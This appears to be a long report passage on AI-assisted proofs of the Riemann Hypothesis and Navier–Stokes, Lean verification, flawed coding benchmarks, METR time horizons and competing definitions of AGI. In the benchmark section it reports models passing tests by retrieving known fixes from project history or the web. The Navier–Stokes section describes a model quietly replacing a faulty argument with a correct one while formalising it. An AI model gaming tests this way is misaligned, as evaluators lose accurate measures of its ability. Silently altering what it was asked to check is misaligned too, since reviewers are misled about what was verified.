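Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has since set out the basic argument in 15 steps, according to the Czech site Root.cz in *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. One central idea, similar to Stepanov's trick, is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. For example, any positive whole number divisible by 2^10 must be at least 1,024, so a smaller one cannot be divisible by it.

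The timeline in Alpöge's note runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result on "Stepanov determinants", to 16 November. The work therefore took about six weeks and apparently drew on another company's machine-written mathematics.

The account of who did what comes from Alpöge himself. His employer, which floated on the stock market that week, benefits if people think highly of Claude, but few mathematicians would want to play down their own part in solving this problem. We cannot tell from his account how far Claude would have got with a less expert partner.

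### Verified, but not yet understood

In his note, Alpöge gave the length of a written version as more than 250,000 pages, and news reports repeated the figure. He withdrew the figure on 23 November, saying it had been a joke. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he had not wanted "any slop writeup attached to this problem", and he admitted that the Lean code was "full of garbage".

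Most of the code did turn out to be unnecessary. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Both prove the same theorems as the original and passed independent checks.

By the end of November, mathematicians had not reviewed any complete explanation of the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page draft, written with the help of three AI systems, lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Two other accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, follow the argument step by step, but AI did much of the writing, and nobody has independently reviewed either in full. In IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford number theorist James Maynard said he was "super excited" that the problem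 was solved, but noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved on its website on 22 November. Its rules require publication, at least two more years after that, and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing is no sign of doubt about the proof. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize.

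On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced a proof that would extend the result to a wider family of zeta functions. Root.cz reports that the proof's code compiles but assumes three outside results as axioms. The extension remains provisional until someone confirms that these axioms match the published theorems they are meant to represent.

### OpenAI's proof about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that it can. The proof covers a fluid under a smooth outside force, which the Clay Institute's wording of the problem allows. It does not settle whether a flow can reach infinite speed without such a force.

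OpenAI set groups of AI agents, all running on an unreleased model, to work on every open Millennium problem. About 100 agents solved a problem related to Navier–Stokes, on fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached a proof 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean.

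Lean accepted the formal version of the proof. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from the 166-page paper. Gregory Eyink of Johns Hopkins University doubted that anyone had fully checked it by hand, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

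The Lean check may also be weaker evidence that the paper's argument is correct than readers would assume. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. Asked to put this argument into Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof of a true theorem, but the original argument was still wrong.

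Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One bound in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code reach different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean supports the theorem but not the written argument, which still needs ordinary peer review. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Mathematicians would have to learn from the written argument for Navier–Stokes.

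### Rival and later results

The night before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released three draft papers on closely related problems, totalling about 245 pages, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*. They also published Lean formalisations, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*. OpenAI acknowledged that they were the first to show a breakdown in fluids without viscosity under an outside force.

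On 20 November, the two announced a Navier–Stokes result stronger than OpenAI's, but the Riemann proof came out the same day and overshadowed it. At the end of the month, the Navier–Stokes result did not appear to have a public certification like the one for the Riemann proof.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the model that produced its Navier–Stokes proof. Williams counts 706 significant results in the release. Many manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors, so Williams's total is not a count of verified theorems.

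### The case for new reasoning

Many earlier results in this debate are hard to interpret because the test problems may have been in the models' training data, but no proof of the Riemann Hypothesis existed for a model to memorise. By contrast, *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that Claude completed a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, producing about 14 million lines. This was an impressive translation, but mathematicians had had a written proof since the 1990s.

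The Navier–Stokes result is slightly weaker evidence. OpenAI could not rule out that data derived from Alpöge and Buckmaster's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Many mathematicians had also expected this to be the next Millennium problem to be solved.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, pointed out that sceptics could previously ask whether the famous problems AI solved just happened to be easy for it. That objection is weaker for the Riemann Hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI and most forecasters expected it to remain unsolved for years longer.

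The proof extends known methods, as most human proofs do. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in March that solving the problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Rubinstein's analysis suggests that the proof makes a surprising connection between the distribution of primes and elliptic curves, which come from a different part of number theory. If mathematicians confirm this as they work through the proof, the objection that it extends known methods will be weak.

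A better reason for caution is that Alpöge, an expert, supplied at least the outline of a new strategy. In the *OMEGA* experiments, reinforcement learning helped a small model least on problems that needed one. People also chose the problem and redirected the agents in OpenAI's project. If Alpöge's account is right, Claude's suggestions went well beyond filling in routine details, but his proof does not show that a model can choose a fruitful direction by itself.

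Outsiders also can't see most of the failed attempts. OpenAI tried all six Millennium problems that were open at the time and reported solving one. Staff moved agents away from the other five, so those aren't clear failures. But nobody outside the company knows how many problems the model attempted before the October release. Without that number, we can't infer much from the 722 manuscripts about how likely the model is to solve a new problem.

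### How much did the automatic check contribute?

Lean does more than confirm the result at the end. Suppose a model writes each line of a proof correctly 99.99% of the time, and its errors are independent. Its chance of writing 76,000 lines without a mistake is

$$0.9999^{76{,}000} \approx 0.0005$$

or about one in 2,000. If Lean rejects each faulty line as it appears, the model has to redo only about eight lines. A very long proof is therefore weak evidence that a model could reason reliably for that long without a checker, just as the million-move Tower of Hanoi solution was mainly a success of its harness.

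An automatic check also makes it useful to run many attempts, because it identifies any that succeed. In Lean, a model that finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts has solved the problem, provided someone pays for the attempts. The same check can supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Most work has no such check. A doctor may learn only after months whether a diagnosis was right, and historians can disagree indefinitely about the causes of a war.

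But a checker rejects invalid steps and does not suggest good ones. Trying steps at random would never reach a proof of this length, so the model must have been good at choosing which ideas to try. The disagreement is about how far that ability extends beyond mathematics.

### What to expect where no such check exists

If the proofs reflect a general ability to reason, similar gains should soon appear in medicine, law and history. Models should give good answers there on the first attempt, and specialists should rate those answers highly without knowing which came from a machine. If the proofs depended on automatic checking, progress should be quick wherever a computer can score the result, as in programming and some AI research, and much slower elsewhere. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making AI better at building AI.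 Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

Both views predict rapid progress in programming, so success there cannot show which is right. Developers may also be able to build automatic checks for more kinds of work. Wedding planning would be hard to check this way, because someone would first have to define a good wedding as exactly as Mathlib defines the Riemann Hypothesis.

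Work on the Riemann proof since its announcement fits the view that automatic checks matter a great deal. Shortening a proof is easy to check, since Lean confirms that it is still valid and anyone can count the lines, and Anthropic's team cut more than 99% of the code in five days. Explaining a proof has no such check, and AI systems have helped to produce one incomplete draft and two accounts of more than 1,000 pages each. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said that OpenAI's fluid paper was "not written for humans". This is a small and early comparison, though, because the accounts appeared within ten days of the announcement, and people can also take years to explain a difficult proof well.

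## Do test scores carry over to real work?

Most employers have no equivalent of Lean to check a model's work, so they often judge the model by its benchmark scores. These scores can be misleading. The model may have seen the answers, the test may mark good answers wrong, or it may measure something other than the ability its makers meant to test. Even a model that usually succeeds may fail too often for the job.

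### Leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of AI programming. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects, and each is a real bug report or request that programmers had already dealt with. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, writes its own fix, and succeeds if the program then passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair ones. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, and progress had slowed.

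OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. In one, the hidden tests require a function called get_annotation, which the problem never mentions, so a correct fix fails unless the model happens to use that name. In another, the problem description covers one bug, but the tests check the fixes for three.

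The audit covered only problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the faulty problems make up 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%, so a model without inside knowledge might struggle to score much above 84%.

Some models had trained on problems from the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter, edit_only, that was missing from the problem description, and GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the approximate version in which the project had added it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test whether three models from different companies could reproduce parts of the benchmark. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and its fix, while Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI did not measure how many points this training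 added to the models' scores.

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew the recommendation because about 30% of the 731 public problems were broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken problems, and a group of engineers found 249. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that judged 15% to 24% of the problems unsolvable.

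Faults can also raise scores. The engineers found that 9.4% of the problems were faulty mainly because their tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix. A model that solved every sound problem and no broken ones would score between 66% and 73%, depending on whose count of broken problems we use, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken ones.

Models could also look up the answer. According to a blog post by the software company Hyrax (2026), Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor blocked the history and restricted web access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had made up about 55 points of the original score, but the model lost only 14, so it could still solve most of those problems, either by working them out or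 from memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied fixes.

### What a benchmark measures

A test with no leaks or faults can still have low construct validity, meaning that it poorly measures the ability its makers say it measures. For example, a written exam on the rules of the road is a poor test of whether someone can drive, even if it accurately tests their knowledge of the rules.

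Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences.

| What the benchmark's developers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or error estimates to compare models | 16.0% |
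| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions concerned abilities whose meaning researchers dispute. The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. Students sit the AIME mathematics competition without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles larger numbers.

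Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K, the set of school word problems, to be a generally valid test of school mathematics, though contamination had probably raised scores over time. They were more doubtful about using it to test logical reasoning in general, as people on both sides of the debate have often done.

The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many benchmarks from companies and testing organisations. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the overall picture.

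### METR's time horizon

METR tries to make scores more meaningful by expressing them in human working time. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long they take, and has each model attempt the same tasks several times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours.

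To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 towards 0, to the model's results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, so that each doubling of task length counts as an equal step. It can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^b}$$

where t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These two points give a b of about 0.585, and the curve then implies the other values in the table.

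| Success rate | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The 99% figure is far outside the range METR can measure, and only illustrates how much the time horizon depends on the chosen success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in 50 were impossible, no model could reach 99%. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace to those at lower rates.

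The gap between Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons also shows that its success depends heavily on the particular task. If it made random slips at a constant rate, its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, not 27. METR saw this directly with GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could tell in advance which tasks suit the model could safely give it much longer ones than the 80% horizon suggests.

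Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. He re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling of the time horizon does not necessarily mean steady progress in ability.

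Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people and used unrealistic tasks. A computer can score all of the tasks, none involves working with other people, and mistakes carry a penalty in only a few. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work in these ways. It also says that its times are closer to what a new employee or freelancer would need than to what someone who already knows the project would need. These differences affect what the horizon means for a workplace, but matter less when comparing two models on the same tasks.

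### When models outgrow the tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks used to estimate the original time horizons took contractors eight hours or less. Once a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the results give little evidence of where its limit lies. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* notes that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 already ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

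METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added longer tasks in January, but only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. In May, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026, based on much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who wrote METR's report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn in its full title that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

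The models did much worse when the task required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results cover only two kinds of task, and the first depends on what one organisation finds useful, but they suggest that a one-week horizon applies to work with a checkable result and not to a week of someone's job.

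### Developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial that directly measured how AI affects work. It recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of about five years, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* mentions this result alongside the rapid growth of METR's time horizons.

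The programmers knew their projects very well, and they had to explain tasks to the model, wait for its code, and then check and correct it. The slowdown therefore does not mean that the models could not write code, and the same help might have saved time for someone new to the project. The programmers also misjudged how AI affected their speed, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

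METR began a follow-up later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. It estimated that AI made programmers from the first trial 18% faster and newly recruited ones 4% faster, but neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. The trial had also become hard to run because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. They declined to take part or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit. METR's earlier finding of a 19% slowdown is therefore out of date, but the follow-up does not provide a reliable figure to replace it.

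### Freelance projects and a research contest

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could do paid freelance work without help. They collected 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video and game development, each with the client's instructions and files and the freelancer's finished work. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%).

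Many of the projects involve images, sound or 3D models, so they differ greatly from METR's programming tasks. An agent also gets no credit for a nearly finished project, although a freelancer might find it useful. The agents are a year older than GPT-6 Astra, so we can't infer from the 2.5% figure what current systems can do. The result does show that in 2025, models with high scores on programming and mathematics benchmarks could still fail at almost all work of another kind.

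AI research gives a closer comparison, because current models are strong at the programming it requires. METR compared how much progress models and people make on it for the same money. Its test was a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's very rough estimate that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 of human work. Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were random noise. The volunteer who maintains the project thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, though many were not very original. The task is easy to score automatically,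 so a lack of clear goals cannot explain the modest gains. But the models started from a program that people had already improved 78 times, which left few easy ideas.

### Work inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents complete tasks that the company's own researchers give them. Between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

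OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. Part of the rise could therefore come from staff choosing more suitable tasks. If they instead delegated harder tasks, the rise would understate the models' progress.

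The iXBT report adds that OpenAI's researchers still consider themselves better than the models at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one researcher said an agent had suggested important ideas. People may overrate their own contributions, so this is weaker evidence than a blind comparison would be.

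A logistic curve like METR's, drawn through the two October figures, crosses 50% at a little over two hours, far below the horizon of a working week on METR's new tasks. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similar gap at 80% success. He puts the horizon for real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long.

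Much of this gap may come from how people estimate the length of a task. Naam notes that an expert who knows the field may work up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR uses. A task that takes an outsider a week might take an OpenAI engineer four hours. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own staff, a 50% horizon of two hours is only about half as long as METR's figure would suggest. At 80% success, Naam's gap would still be three to four times after a tenfold correction. He also projected his benchmark estimates from a general index of AI ability rather than measuring them directly.

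### Why faster coding may not mean more releases

Even when a model does a task well, the organisation around it may not produce much more. Suppose that writing code is a share s of the work behind a release, AI makes that part k times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is then

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

In an invented example where writing code is half of the work and AI makes it three times as fast, the formula gives 1.5, or 50% more releases. Even instant coding would only double the number of releases, because people would still have to decide what to build, review the code and test the product. The formula also assumes that the additional code is as good as the rest, and some of it may not be. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had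 passed SWE-bench's tests, for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions. Maintainers also reject some human code, so not all of these rejections reflect a weakness of AI.

There is some evidence that AI has sped up work at Anthropic. Naam reports that METR estimated Anthropic's internal measure of AI ability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that help from AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic had METR redact much of the evidence.

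### Why is there a gap?

Slow adoption may explain why AI has changed most workplaces less than its scores suggest. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record for working independently won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control. That reluctance is partly reasonable, given that models fail a fifth or half of the time. But slow adoption cannot explain the Remote Labor Index results or OpenAI's success rates, because those count only tasks that an agent attempted.

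Missing context is a better explanation for the results inside companies. An employee knows past decisions, unwritten rules and what a manager wants, and an agent that lacks this information can fail however well it reasons. If so, better access to documents and conversations should raise its success rate without any change to the model. Missing context explains less of the failure on the Remote Labor Index, where agents received the same instructions and files as the freelancers. It also explains little of the failure on METR's programming tasks, which the designers made self-contained.

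Human bottlenecks can limit output, as with software releases, and can cancel out the time AI saves when someone has to check everything it writes. But they cannot explain the test designs that METR's staff found useless or the models' weaker scoring of philosophical arguments, because these are failures in the work itself.

When a model does well on tasks with checkable results but badly on others that need similar knowledge, the most likely explanation is that it has failed to generalise. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards depends on automatic checks, so work that calls for judgement differs in a known way from much of the training. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests were used. These results fit with *OMEGA*, in which training a small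 model on standard problems helped it very little on problems that needed a new strategy.

The evidence is still indirect, because developers do not publish their training data and tasks that need judgement may simply be harder. People also find it harder to design a useful experiment than to write a program that passes a test. But if difficulty were the whole explanation, models should do badly mainly on tasks that people also find hard. In METR's comparison on philosophical arguments, people did better than the models on the same task, which is evidence against that explanation, but it is a single case.

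## What would count as AGI, and has it arrived?

A model that can finish a week of programming but can't design a useful test of AI would count as AGI under some definitions and not under others. The name comes from an email discussion about a book title, according to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it, and the participants adopted it in 2002 without agreeing on a test for it. They wanted a new term because people were using "artificial intelligence" for chess programs and spam filters. The physicist Mark Gubrud had written of AGI in 1997, but hardly anyone had noticed.

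### Environments, jobs and levels

In 2007, Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wrote it as a sum over all environments that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. Nobody can calculate an agent's score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. A real test has to use a sample of environments, such as the small one in ARC-AGI-3's games. The formula ranks agents but doesn't set a score at which an agent becomes an AGI. Astra's near-perfect result on those games is therefore evidence of a high rank, but no result could settle whether Astra is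 an AGI by this definition.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares this standard with Astra's scores on three tests of practical work: 72.6% on operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with several steps. These scores show progress towards autonomy, but they don't measure how well people would do on the same tasks. The tests also leave out physical work, which makes up much of paid work. Even in AI research, where models are strong, OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers gave them.

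Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) rates the breadth of a system's abilities separately from how well it performs, so a chess program can be superhuman without being general. The lowest level of performance, "emerging", is roughly that of an unskilled person, while "competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google similarly argues, in an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that the first LLMs were already general, though barely articulate, because people could ask them in ordinary language to do almost anything. A model could therefore be an emerging AGI for years before it was a competent one.

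### A human profile in ten parts

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a more specific standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed from a century of data on human mental tests. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

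| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about novel problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

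GPT-5 gained most of its points in mathematics, novel problems and hearing, but still scored zero for storing new memories, which includes remembering a user's correction and applying it later without a reminder. 虎嗅网 points out that Astra discards the shorthand it invents for one task and cannot build on it in the next. This may be a similar weakness, but it is not a test score. Hendrycks and colleagues published a list of tasks to assess by hand rather than a fixed dataset, so anyone can apply the test to a newer model.

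Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the points. A system that scores 100% on one ability and 0% on another has the same average as a system that scores 50% on both, although the first may be useless for any task that needs both abilities. He proposes a family of averages,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the separate abilities. The ordinary average has p = 1, and lower values of p penalise weak abilities more. Fourati takes the mean of the results for p between −1 and 1. GPT-5 then drops from 58% (he uses a slightly different total) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

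Fourati's figures depend heavily on how he treats GPT-5's score of zero. At p = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but replacing zeros with 1% would have given about 39%. His objection matters more for measuring progress than for deciding what counts as AGI, because every average in the family reaches 100% only when all ten scores do.

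A more basic doubt is whether a test designed for people measures the same ability in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats this as an open question. A person who can repeat a long list of numbers has a good working memory, but a model can repeat it by rereading the list. Hendrycks and colleagues also left physical skills and specialised job knowledge out of their test, so a system could score 100 and still not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

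### The exchange in *Nature*

In early 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four researchers at the University of California San Diego, who argue that current LLMs already have general intelligence. An account by Johnson, a writer at their university, sets out the reasoning, which can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. General intelligence means strong performance across many domains, such as language, mathematics, science and practical reasoning. It does not require perfection, mastery of every skill, a human-like mind or a body.
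2. We credit people with general intelligence because of what they can do, and should judge machines by the same kind of evidence.
3. Leading LLMs converse well and do expert work in several domains. In one Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, and later models have reached gold-medal standard in olympiads.
4. Current LLMs therefore have general intelligence in the sense that individual people do.

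Gary Marcus, whose small networks failed to copy odd binary numbers in 1998, replied in *Nature* with two colleagues. Their longer version, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence means flexible and reliable competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones.
2. A system can do well on benchmarks without such competence, because developers can train it for the tests and because very different processes can produce the same answers.
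3. Outside the tests, current models are brittle, too confident when evidence is thin, and dependent on people to set their tasks and correct their mistakes.
4. Benchmark success therefore does not establish general intelligence, and the other evidence counts against it.

The two sides' definitions differ less than their conclusions suggest. Both require flexible competence, and neither requires a machine to be perfect. They disagree about autonomy. Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect a general intelligence to pursue its own goals, whereas Chen and colleagues regard that as a separate matter. But their main disagreement is over the second premise, whether test results that would convince us about a person should also convince us about a machine.

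Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that a given score supports a weaker conclusion about a model than about a person. People who do well in one broad area tend to do well in others, a pattern that Fourati cites against simple averaging, so we can infer a lot about a person from a few test results. We can safely assume that a student who wins an olympiad medal will remember tomorrow what we tell them today, but GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories. Models also solved one version of the Alice problems and failed another with slightly different numbers.

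Chen and colleagues can reply that LLMs have passed tests in so many domains that little depends on this assumption. They also point out that people have false memories and biases, yet we don't deny them general intelligence. That defence works for occasional mistakes, but it is less convincing if a model makes mistakes where nobody would expect them, because users then can't tell when to rely on it.

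To support their third premise, the critics dismissed AI solutions to open problems in mathematics as quick recombination of existing techniques, and said that models struggle with long tasks. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and METR's week-long tasks have since weakened both points, at least where software can check the result. The critics also cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but that depends on how companies adopt AI as well as on what it can do. Their evidence on judgement is more relevant. When people and models rated the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was mixed, people withheld judgement while models gave confident answers.

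The critics' appeal to underlying processes also fits poorly with the definition they cite from Legg and Hutter, which is based only on how well an agent achieves its goals. A model that succeeded in a wide enough range of unfamiliar environments would be intelligent by that definition, whatever its internal processes. The critics' argument is strongest as a complaint that existing tests cover too few of those environments, a problem that better tests could in principle resolve.

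### "We're there"

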